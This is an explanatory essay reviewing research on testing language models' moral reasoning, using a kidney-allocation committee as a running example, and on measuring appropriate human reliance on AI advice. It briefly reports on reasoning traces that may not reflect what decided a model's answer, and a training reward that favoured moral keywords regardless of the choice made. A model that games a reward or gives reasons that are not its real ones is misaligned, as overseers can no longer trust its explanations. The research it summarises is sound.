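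Course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, in *Moral evaluations*, contain two cases that could help test whether a model's reasoning matches human values. In both, a man is infertile and his father offers to help the couple have a child. In the first, the father insists on sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the second, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone consents with full knowledge. A model that had only learned to condemn anything resembling incest would probably condemn both.

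Another problem is that moral decisions have many dimensions, and context determines which ones matter. In UAB Reporter's example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Tests should therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant details. They should also vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when researchers asked for a short open-ended reply instead of a multiple-choice one.

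The last problem is moral pluralism, which UAB Reporter describes as variation in moral norms across cultures and domains that a clever test can't remove. It reports that the authors suggest a global effort to develop culturally specific evaluations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* emphasises that the models themselves can argue from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding to any of them. The committee would therefore have to decide which answers are acceptable, and then find out whether the AI's answer reflects a settled policy or only how the question was worded.

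### The case for looking beyond verdicts

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the ethical competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, often from crowd workers or experts. *Beyond Verdicts* argues that this approach is mistaken for most difficult moral questions. Reasonable people disagree about these questions, and different methods of combining their judgements into one "correct" answer give different results. The combined judgements may also contradict one another.

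They also object that most tests largely pick out the relevant facts for the model, since a short scenario already contains those its writer considered important. The kidney cases are an extreme example because they reduce each patient to a few attributes. A real file might run to hundreds of pages, and the fact that should decide the case might appear once, in a nurse's note. An AI that weighs three listed attributes exactly as the committee does could still overlook that note.

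Their argument about justifications bears most directly on joint decisions. A justification is useful to other people because it commits whoever gives it to treating similar cases similarly. But none of the 69 papers tested whether the models' justifications were the real reasons for their verdicts.

Snoswell and colleagues would look for the qualities of a reasonable agent instead of a correct answer. Such an agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can support them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes. This standard suits a society whose members disagree, but it is not enough for the committee. Choosing C and choosing D are both reasonable, so an AI could have all four qualities and still give waiting a fifth of the weight that the committee gives it. Snoswell and colleagues partly address this by asking that people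 be able to steer a model towards their own moral outlook, within reasonable limits, but only 13 of the papers tested for this.

### Does reliance require competence?

Haas and colleagues claim that moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is weaker than the claim, which some people may conclude, that only moral competence justifies relying on an AI's moral advice. The stronger claim rests on the danger that an AI is right for the wrong reasons. Suppose the hospital's clerks have always put the file of the patient with more to gain first, and the AI always picks the first file. Its record will look excellent, but if a new clerk sorts the files alphabetically, the AI will sometimes pick the patient with less to gain.

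One objection is that the cause of an AI's performance doesn't matter if the performance is reliable enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. If the task is narrow enough, the hospital could even test every possible case. For example, if patients differ only in whole years gained (from 0 to 20) and whole years waited (from 0 to 10), there are 231 possible patients and 26,565 possible pairs. If an AI matched the committee's rule on every pair, in every file order, there would be nothing left to worry about, though a hospital that had such a rule would hardly need the AI.

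The hospital can test only a sample of real files. If the AI and the committee agree on 200 randomly chosen cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 1.5% of cases like those. But if a shortage of donors lengthens the waiting list, more pairs will fall into the range where the two rules disagree, and the estimate will no longer apply. Good test results justify relying on the AI only when future cases resemble the tested ones. Lazar argues that AI agents with broad tasks will meet too many kinds of situation for anyone to write all the rules in advance, so they need to recognise and act on reasons. He also accepts that developers could reduce this need by restricting what the systems do, though this would make them less useful. For kidney allocation, the restriction seems worth the lost usefulness.

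The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect because doctors could see whether patients' fevers fell, but no outcome shows whether a year of waiting deserves 1 point or 0.2. Value judgements can be reliable only in the sense that they reliably agree with someone's judgement or with a rule someone has chosen.

Another objection is that nobody holds human advisers to this standard. A student quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's slides asks whether people could prove their own moral competence on the tests proposed for language models. Many probably could not, since some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees changed their minds during their interviews.

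Lazar replies that institutions, other people's reactions and ordinary moral psychology keep human inconsistency in check, and that human limitations should not limit what people aim for in AI. The second point doesn't show that people should refuse to rely on an imperfect system in the meantime. His point about institutions is stronger. If a committee member gives waiting too little weight, other members can question or outvote her, and the hospital can replace her. If a hundred hospitals use the same model and it gives waiting an odd weight, all of them are affected at once, and each may take the others' agreement as reassurance.

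The objections show that the claim is too strong. A hospital can reasonably rely on an AI whose competence it has not established if it has tested the AI on cases like those the AI will face and someone can notice and correct the AI's errors. The further the AI's work extends beyond those cases, the more evidence the hospital needs that the AI responds to the right considerations.

### Whose values?

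This leaves open whom the AI should agree with. A committee member's present preferences are the easiest to study, because researchers can ask her to decide cases and infer how much weight she gives each factor. If she currently gives waiting and years gained equal weight, an AI that matches her will choose D over C. It will also reproduce any grudge she holds against patients who drink.

Her reflective values may favor a different option. If, like the committee in the earlier example, she would lower the weight on waiting to 0.5 after thinking it over, an AI that matched those values would choose C and contradict what she now believes. It should then give her the reasons for C and let her decide whether they persuade her. It should not act on its prediction of what she would come to think, because she never gave it the authority to do so.

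A profession's norms may differ from both. Suppose the hospital's rules forbid considering dependants. Most of the human participants in the study by Dickerson and colleagues favoured the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, so a model that ignored dependants would comply with the hospital but fail to match them. A spread of verdicts would also be a fault here, because professional rules are meant to ensure that similar patients receive similar treatment whoever is on duty. A doctor can also follow the rule while believing, on reflection, that it is wrong.

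When the public is divided, there may be no single set of weights for an AI to match. Suppose 60% of people give each year of waiting 1 point and 40% give it 0.2. Everyone chooses A over B, but 60% choose D over C and 40% choose C. An AI that used the average weight, 0.68, would choose D with the majority, by 10.08 points to 9.68, even though nobody holds that weight.

As Libert and colleagues note, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguish several ways a model could respect such disagreement. It could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt the perspective its users specify, or give each answer as often as people in the population do. For a committee that keeps the final decision, the range of answers is probably the most useful, because members can see who would object and why. A program that allocates kidneys on its own must still choose one patient, so someone has to decide how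 to combine the public's views.

The model may already have values from another source. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company's judgements often enter the model through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds, before any user asks a question. Reducing many moral outlooks to a list of principles or a score makes training possible, but it also determines which disagreements can still affect the result. The committee can tell the model to count a year of waiting as much as a year of life. It should then present C and D again and check whether the verdict changes to D.

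## What tests of moral reasoning in language models have found

The committee can compare its weights with a model's on pairs such as C and D, but only for the few facts the committee thinks to vary. Researchers have tested many models on thousands of dilemmas. Their tests apply different standards, so a model can raise every consideration a philosopher would and still rank two patients in an order most people reject.

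### Marking the analysis instead of the verdict

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, scored models' analyses of moral dilemmas rather than their verdicts. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote at least 20 scoring criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each set. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked, while in others an AI must act alone.

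The experts weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. For the kidney case, they might give +3 to comparing how much each patient would benefit, +2 to mentioning Patient B's longer wait, +1 to asking what would happen to his children, and −3 to treating his past drinking as proof that he deserves nothing. In effect, a response earns points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids. If it compares the benefits and avoids the mistake about drinking, but mentions neither the wait nor the children, it earns 6 of the 9 points, or 67%.

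An analysis can score well whichever patient it favours. To check this, the researchers had experts write good analyses of 30 dilemmas, about 500 words each, and had other experts argue for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the test measures which considerations a model raises and how it relates them. It doesn't show whether people would accept the verdict or the weight the model gives each consideration.

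The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, mainly on their reasoning traces (for commercial models, usually summaries of them). On average, the traces met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice, 52.7% for identifying relevant considerations, and 47.9% for integrating them. These averages are calculated from the results for each model; the paper's text gives 77.5% for harm and 41.5% for integration. The comparison is a little unfair to integration, because a trace can avoid harmful advice by recommending nothing, but it must make an argument to show how two considerations bear on each other. A score of about half is also less damning than it looks, given how the philosophers' own good analyses scored.

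The length of a reasoning trace also affects its score. In several model families a smaller model beat the largest one, probably because it wrote a longer trace, which gave it more chances to meet a criterion. After the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families for which they report this comparison. A language model marked the traces. It scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with human markers, so many of its marks must be wrong.

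### When models write the rubric

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar respond to these results by arguing that nobody who answers a moral question tries to mention everything relevant, so an omission from an open-ended answer is poor evidence that the model couldn't have raised the point. They therefore asked models to write the marking rubric, as the philosophers had done. A judge then checked how much of the philosophers' rubric appeared in each model's.

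| Model | Human rubric captured by the model's own list (%) | Score of its open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |

The last two rows are a problem for the reply. Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, with about three billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Yet its list captured almost as much as Gemini's, and the list from the 8-billion-parameter Llama captured more. The large and small models differ by about 14 points or more on open answers but hardly at all on the lists.

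Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what is morally relevant. They may be right, but their measure could also reward long lists. A list of twenty or more general points ("considers everyone affected", "acknowledges uncertainty") will overlap with many rubrics. Marking each list against the rubric for an unrelated dilemma would test this. If the list still captured 60% or 70% of that rubric, the original result would be weak evidence that the model understood the particular case.

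The points the models added to the human lists give some support to this worry. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, the researchers counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a human had made. Many of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Human experts more often named specific consequences for someone's career or for an institution. In the kidney committee example, "considers the family" is like the models' points, while noticing that Patient B's sister has already agreed to take the children is like the experts'.

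Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers marked too strictly. The instructions for *MoReBench* asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, but many criteria required a particular wording or combined two requirements. A model flagged 44% of the criteria as too specific and rewrote them, and a second model reviewed the changes. The average score for open answers then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Under the revised criteria, a four-billion-parameter model scored 89.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2%. The original rubric may well have been unfair, but the revised one is too easy to distinguish good analyses from adequate ones.

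Zhu and Lazar say that without people's scores on the same task, nobody can tell whether 60% is better or worse than people would do. As a rough comparison, the experts' 500-word analyses earned a little over half the marks under the same scoring rule. The models' open answers scored higher, perhaps only because they were longer. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't establish whether a model's recommendation follows from the way it weighed the considerations, which the kidney committee needs to know.

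### Where people disagree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the spread of models' verdicts matched the spread of people's. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Because models have trained on that forum, the researchers had a model retell each story in neutral terms and kept only the stories it no longer recognised. They then asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from models with the share from people.

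The models' judgments were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. When opinion was evenly divided, GPT models differed from people by about 34 percentage points on average. For instance, half the commenters might call someone's conduct acceptable while a model does so in 84% of runs. Combining the ten models into a panel reduced the difference only to about 30 points, and telling a model to answer as a person of a given age and gender didn't help.

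This pattern is partly arithmetic. If a model always returns the majority's verdict, its distribution is off by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by 0.5 when they split evenly. Any decisive system will therefore match people less well as they disagree more, however good its judgement. The result is a reason not to use a model as a stand-in for public opinion, but it doesn't show that the model's advice is worse on divisive cases.

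The researchers also sorted the values behind the reasons into 60 categories. Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. These figures are evidence about the range of values considered, but not about how much weight each received. They also compare a few models with many people, since each dilemma had about 32 human judgements, and any one commenter might also rely on a handful of favourite values. Still, a committee of eight people would probably bring more kinds of reason to a case than eight runs of one model.

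Russo and colleagues widened the range of values in a model's reasoning by telling it which values to reason from, sampled from those that people raise on the same topic. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%.

### How models weigh kidney patients

The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues comes closer to testing how much weight models give each factor. In one experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These options give eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with those from 30 runs of each model.

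People and models agreed on the two strongest candidates and the two weakest. For the candidates in between, people generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models based their choices on a single fact. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even when that patient drank heavily and had had cancer and the older patient had neither problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People made more exceptions, and sometimes preferred an older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

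Philosophers call such a rule a lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A weighted sum can produce the same choices in this experiment if the weight on age is larger than the weights on drinking and health combined. The two ages were 40 years apart, so the results can't show whether DeepSeek's models would still put age first if the gap were a single year. A committee could find out by narrowing the gap to see whether the verdict changes.

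In another experiment, when one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models often disagreed with the majority's choice. The models gave relatively more weight to the years a transplant would add and to how much the patient could work afterwards, and people gave relatively more to waiting time and obesity. The imaginary AI that gave a year of waiting only 0.2 points likewise gave waiting time less weight than its committee did.

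Besides a coin flip, the researchers tried "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Some models responded to the wording, but none expressed indecision often, so wording alone doesn't explain their reluctance to flip a coin. If a committee member can't choose between C and D, the others learn that the case is close, but a firm recommendation from a model may hide that.

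Training models on people's choices improved their predictions of what people would choose more than their predictions of when people would be undecided. Each of 132 people had decided 40 cases, and the researchers trained four models on 30 cases per person and tested them on the other ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the level of a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When people could also choose a coin flip, the trained models began to express indecision roughly as often as people did, but over 60% of these responses were on cases where the person had made a choice. The models also missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models saw only descriptions of the patients and people hesitate over different cases.

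### Responsible for the illness, but not less entitled to care

The note about past drinking could count against Patient B because alcohol might damage the new kidney, or because he is partly to blame for his illness. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) isolated the second reason. They asked 12 models to choose between two patients who needed a kidney, and tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking, and the scenario ruled out any medical difference between the two. The models answered questions from an earlier study of people, first about responsibility and then about who should receive care, so the researchers could compare how much weight models and people gave to responsibility at each stage.

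People and models held patients almost equally responsible for the harmful behaviour itself, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. Both held patients less responsible for their disease, and for losing the transplant, if the patients had given up the habit after their diagnosis. But when asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose the patient without the harmful habit. Models mostly chose to decide at random, and picked that patient only 9.4% of the time when they reasoned at length first and 24.7% of the time when they did not. They also rated allocation by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

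The exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the less culpable patient, and GPT-5.4-mini, which resembled people most but picked the more culpable patient about a fifth of the time, compared with 3.2% for people. For most models, longer reasoning raised the responsibility ratings but did not bring the allocations closer to people's. In the reasoning traces, models that rated the patient as highly responsible usually acknowledged this and then set it aside in favor of fairness. The hint experiments showed that such passages may not record what decided the answer, but here they do agree with the separate ratings of unfairness.

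The models' answers also depended much more than people's on whether the patient could have known the risk. Without extended reasoning, the models favoured the less culpable patient 37.4% of the time when the other patient had known the danger and 12.6% when he could not have known about it. People's answers barely changed. The models treated a patient who had received false information much like one who had received none, whether the false information came from a person or an AI.

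These results seem to contradict the finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues tried the earlier wording and found that it didn't explain the difference. They point instead to the scenario, in which the patients differ only in a trait that models don't use to choose between them. Models favoured lighter drinkers in the earlier kidney study, but that study didn't rule out a medical reason. The models may have treated drinking as a predictor of the transplant's success in that study, but as grounds for blame in this one. The hip-replacement version weakly supports this reading. Smoking made recovery harder in that version but hadn't caused the illness, and models chose the non-smoker in 23% of runs, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer. A few models accounted for most of that difference.

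A committee that read only a model's judgment that Patient B bears some responsibility might agree, and wrongly expect that judgment to affect the recommendation. But this gap isn't necessarily a fault in the models, because their recommendations were consistent with their stated view that responsibility should not affect treatment. Many hospitals would prefer that position to the one most participants took, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the participants were right. The models were misaligned by the public's standard, but a committee whose rules forbid penalising past behaviour might find them better aligned than its own members.

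### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

Other models seem to fail in a simpler way, by giving reasons that don't fit their choices. Hosseini and colleagues mention work by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) on this "value-action gap", in which a model states a preference for one value and then chooses against it in a concrete scenario. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, using Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which describes six stages of moral reasoning. People at the lowest stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those in the middle from social expectations and rules, and those at the highest from abstract principles such as universal rights.

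Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas and collected more than 600 responses, which another language model assigned to stages. About 86% of the responses fell in stages 5 and 6. The researchers put the figure for human adults at roughly 20%, with about half at stage 4. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. The models' choices generally matched their reasons, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers placed at stage 3 or 4. The researchers call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers.

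The evidence for this interpretation is weak in several places. The human percentages are approximations, which the researchers attribute partly to the Moral Machine experiment. That study asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, and didn't sort their reasoning into stages. Psychologists also dispute Kohlberg's theory, as the researchers acknowledge. The judges were language models trained much like the models they judged, so they may have rewarded the same lofty vocabulary. The researchers also acknowledge a risk of circularity, since developers train models to produce answers that resemble the highest stages. The measure of how far models diverge from people is unclear, because one caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across models, while another reports values above 0.60 for all of them.

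Another problem with the mismatch between reasons and choices is that Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can reach the same choice from any stage. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Someone might oppose the theft because he fears prison or because he thinks property rights are universal. It is therefore hard to say what makes a choice belong to stage 3 without considering the reason for it.

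The study shows that models' moral language is elevated and changes little from case to case. It shows less by the committee's standards, because it compares the kinds of reasons that models and people give, but not their verdicts or how much weight they give each reason. A model that appeals to human dignity in every case might still favour the patient who has waited longer in one case and the younger patient in the next.

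### Details that should not matter

The models in these studies read descriptions without distracting details. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added distractions to test whether models change their verdicts only when something relevant changes, as they should. They collected 60 short stories and images with no bearing on the dilemmas, some pleasant (a picnic), some neutral and some unpleasant (a foul smell). They left out serious events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty. They placed the stories and images before moral questions, including easy ones such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

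Unpleasant stories generally made models more likely to choose the action that broke a moral rule, and harsher in judging other people. The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of choosing the right action in easy cases fell by more than 30 percentage points on average. Other papers tend to quote this figure, but it comes from a very small model that did worse with any added story, even a pleasant one. When Shaw and colleagues compared unpleasant stories with neutral ones, the largest drop was a little over 10 points. GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model they tested, showed no significant change in its judgements of other people's conduct, although unpleasant stories slightly affected its own choices in the easy cases.

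Libert and colleagues found that rewording can also change a model's verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites a similar result by Bonagiri and colleagues (2024). Irrelevant influences can affect people too. Psychologists have reported that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes people more helpful, though others question such experiments. Real patient files are full of irrelevant detail, such as a remark that Patient B complained about the food, so the committee should include some of it when it tests altered files.

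### Training a model to reason from a theory

Developers could try to correct some of these problems by training a model to reason in a chosen way. Instructions without training are only partly effective. When Chiu and colleagues asked models to analyse 150 dilemmas within a given moral theory, the models met about 65% of the experts' standards for utilitarianism (judging actions by the good they produce) and for Kant's ethics of duty. They met 58% for virtue ethics (considering what a person of good character would do).

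An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model towards utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics in turn. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 dilemmas from each point of view and record which of two actions it favoured. For the main training, they kept 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, using 119 to train the model and 50 to test it. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. Claude's utilitarian answer was to kill him, and its other two answers were to refuse.

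The model wrote several answers to each dilemma, and training shifted it towards those with higher rewards. An answer gained 3 points for choosing the action that matched the target theory and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also gained 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. Among answers with the same number of keywords, those with the right choice always scored higher. But a wrong choice with seven keywords still scored 1 point overall, so training encouraged the model to use the keywords whether or not it followed the theory.

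On the test dilemmas, the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for duty-based ethics from 0.207 to 0.657. Training towards virtue ethics brought no improvement on the starting score of 0.586. An and Du converted the matches into scores that add up to 1 across the three theories, so the figures are not percentages of correct choices and can make a modest preference look strong. They also reported the best result from any point in training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas, which inflates the scores. The score for duty-based ethics peaked halfway through training and then declined.

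Even so, the utilitarian result suggests that training on about a hundred dilemmas can change how a small model chooses in new ones. The result measures agreement with verdicts from Claude's version of utilitarianism, which real utilitarians might dispute. Few hospital committees hold a single moral theory. To match a committee that gives equal weight to years gained and years waited, a model would need training on that committee's own decisions, as in the kidney study, including enough cases like C and D to reveal the committee's weights. The committee would also have to test whether the model's reasons had changed along with its choices, because a model can learn separately to write like a utilitarian and to choose like one.

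## Appropriate reliance on AI advice

Even a model that does well in tests will sometimes give the committee bad advice, so the committee has to decide in each case whether to follow it. Relying on a system in this way is different from trusting it. A doctor with no time to check a forecast may follow a system she distrusts, while a colleague who praises the same system may ignore its advice.

Trust predicts reliance only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust will learn a little about who follows the AI, but not whether they follow it in the right cases.

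Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Discrimination is the rate at which a person accepts right advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice, so someone who accepts 90% of both has a discrimination of zero. Augmentation means the person does better with the AI than alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the person with the AI must do better than either the person or the AI alone.

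### A hundred forecasts

These definitions need cases with a known answer. Suppose the hospital takes the files of 100 past transplants and asks a doctor and an AI, separately, whether each kidney was still working five years later. Both are right in 55 cases, only the AI in 25, only the doctor in 10, and neither in 10. In total, the AI scores 80 and the doctor 65. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either of them had it would score 90.

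The doctor answers each question, sees the AI's answer, and may then change her own. She has a choice to make only in the 35 cases where they disagree. At first, she accepts the AI's answer in 70% of the 25 cases where it alone is right, and keeps her own in 50% of the 10 cases where she alone is right. Her score is 55 + 17.5 + 5 = 77.5. The hospital then redesigns the screen so that the AI's answers look more authoritative. She now accepts the AI's answer in 84% of the cases where it alone is right, but keeps her own in only 30% of the cases where she alone is right. Her score rises to 55 + 21 + 3 = 79.

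| | Old screen | New screen | Always follows the AI | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 70% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 50% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Discrimination (points) | 20 | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| Score out of 100 | 77.5 | 79 | 80 | 90 |

Her accuracy went up even though she became worse at telling right advice from wrong. The AI is right in 25 of the 35 disagreements, so agreeing with it more often raises her accuracy even if she chooses those cases badly. With both screens she shows augmentation but not synergy. To beat the AI while accepting 84% of its right advice, she would have to keep more than 40% of her own right answers.

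A rise in accuracy or agreement is therefore weak evidence that people are using advice well. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy or agreement from their review. Many researchers instead report two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's answer when it is right (70% with the old screen). Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong (50%). One rate can rise while the other falls, as happens when the hospital changes the screen. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

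A single combined score can hide whether people are able to tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

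### Grading the outcome or the policy

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that researchers have not defined appropriate reliance well. Under one common definition it gives, people rely appropriately on AI when they agree with its right recommendations and disagree with its wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues, as quoted by Raees and Papangelis, define it as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Under both definitions, whether reliance is appropriate in a given case depends on the outcome.

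Grading by outcomes can be unfair to a doctor who made the best possible use of what she knew. Suppose that 10 of the 35 disagreements concern patients with a rare condition. In those cases the doctor is right six times and the AI four. In the other 25, the AI is right 21 times and the doctor four. If nothing else in the files helps, her best policy is to keep her own answer for patients with the condition and follow the AI for everyone else. She scores 55 + 6 + 21 = 82. She is still graded as having over-relied four times and under-relied four times, though she had no way of reaching 90.

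Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, would grade her policy instead. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when the two disagree:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is the rate at which an ideal decision-maker would accept the AI's recommendations. This decision-maker knows how often the AI and the person are right in each kind of case, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. In the example, they would accept 25 of the 35 recommendations, or 71%. With the new screen, the doctor accepts 28 (21 right and seven wrong), or 80%, so she over-relies on the AI.

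The framework also measures the loss from over-reliance. The doctor's score of 79 is three points below 82. An ideal decision-maker who had to accept 28 recommendations would accept all 25 for ordinary patients and three for patients with the condition, for an average score of 81.4. Following the AI too often therefore accounts for only 0.6 of the missing points. The other 2.4 come from following it in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

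Grading by outcomes can lead to the wrong remedy. With the old screen, the doctor scores lower than the AI alone and would score higher if she deferred more. But she accepts half of the wrong advice and rejects only 30% of the right advice, so a researcher comparing these rates might conclude that her main problem is over-reliance. Guo and colleagues argue that published studies contain this contradiction.

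Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt far more, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped very little. They also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers.

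The ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard for participants. Nearly every case in these experiments was unique, and Guo and colleagues used the same data to work out the best choices and to score them, so their method overstates what anyone could have achieved. They report that a more conservative method supported their conclusions. But the ideal decision-maker still knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case, and participants usually don't.

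### Whether participants could have known better

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can blame a poor decision on biased reasoning only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, and only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

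In one of their illustrations, participants decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 100 flights in 1,000 are late, it flags 80 of them along with 180 punctual ones, so only 31% of its warnings are correct. If half of all flights are late, 80% of its warnings are correct. Ignoring a warning is sensible in the first case but not in the second, and participants can't tell which applies.

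Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers explain the possible choices, the scoring and the background frequencies to participants, and compare participants' scores with the best they could have reached. Researchers could then begin to separate causes of error that call for different remedies. The doctor might start with a wrong idea of how often kidneys fail, misread the AI's display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or reach the right conclusion and still choose badly.

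One reply is that people outside the laboratory rarely have this information either, so an experiment that withholds it may be more realistic. That is a fair defence of the finding that people follow wrong advice, but it doesn't show that they reasoned badly in doing so.

### Following a chatbot that is often wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a widely discussed preprint, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it or ignore it. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and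 the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, about 14 points fewer (the abstract gives 15). They opened the chatbot only a little over half the time, and these figures include the puzzles on which they didn't. When they did open it, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

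People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time in the preprint's first experiment and 73.2% of the time in all three experiments combined. Other accounts of the preprint cite one figure or the other, and both are correct. In the combined data, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still failed 7.1% of the time.

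Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender". The chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it solved roughly 51% of the puzzles overall, some five points more than people without it. Access therefore did not leave participants worse off on balance, despite what the term suggests, though their average confidence rose by more than their accuracy, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Participants had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong so often, and anyone who had seen chatbots solve such puzzles had some reason to believe the chatbot. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to an AI is not inherently irrational.

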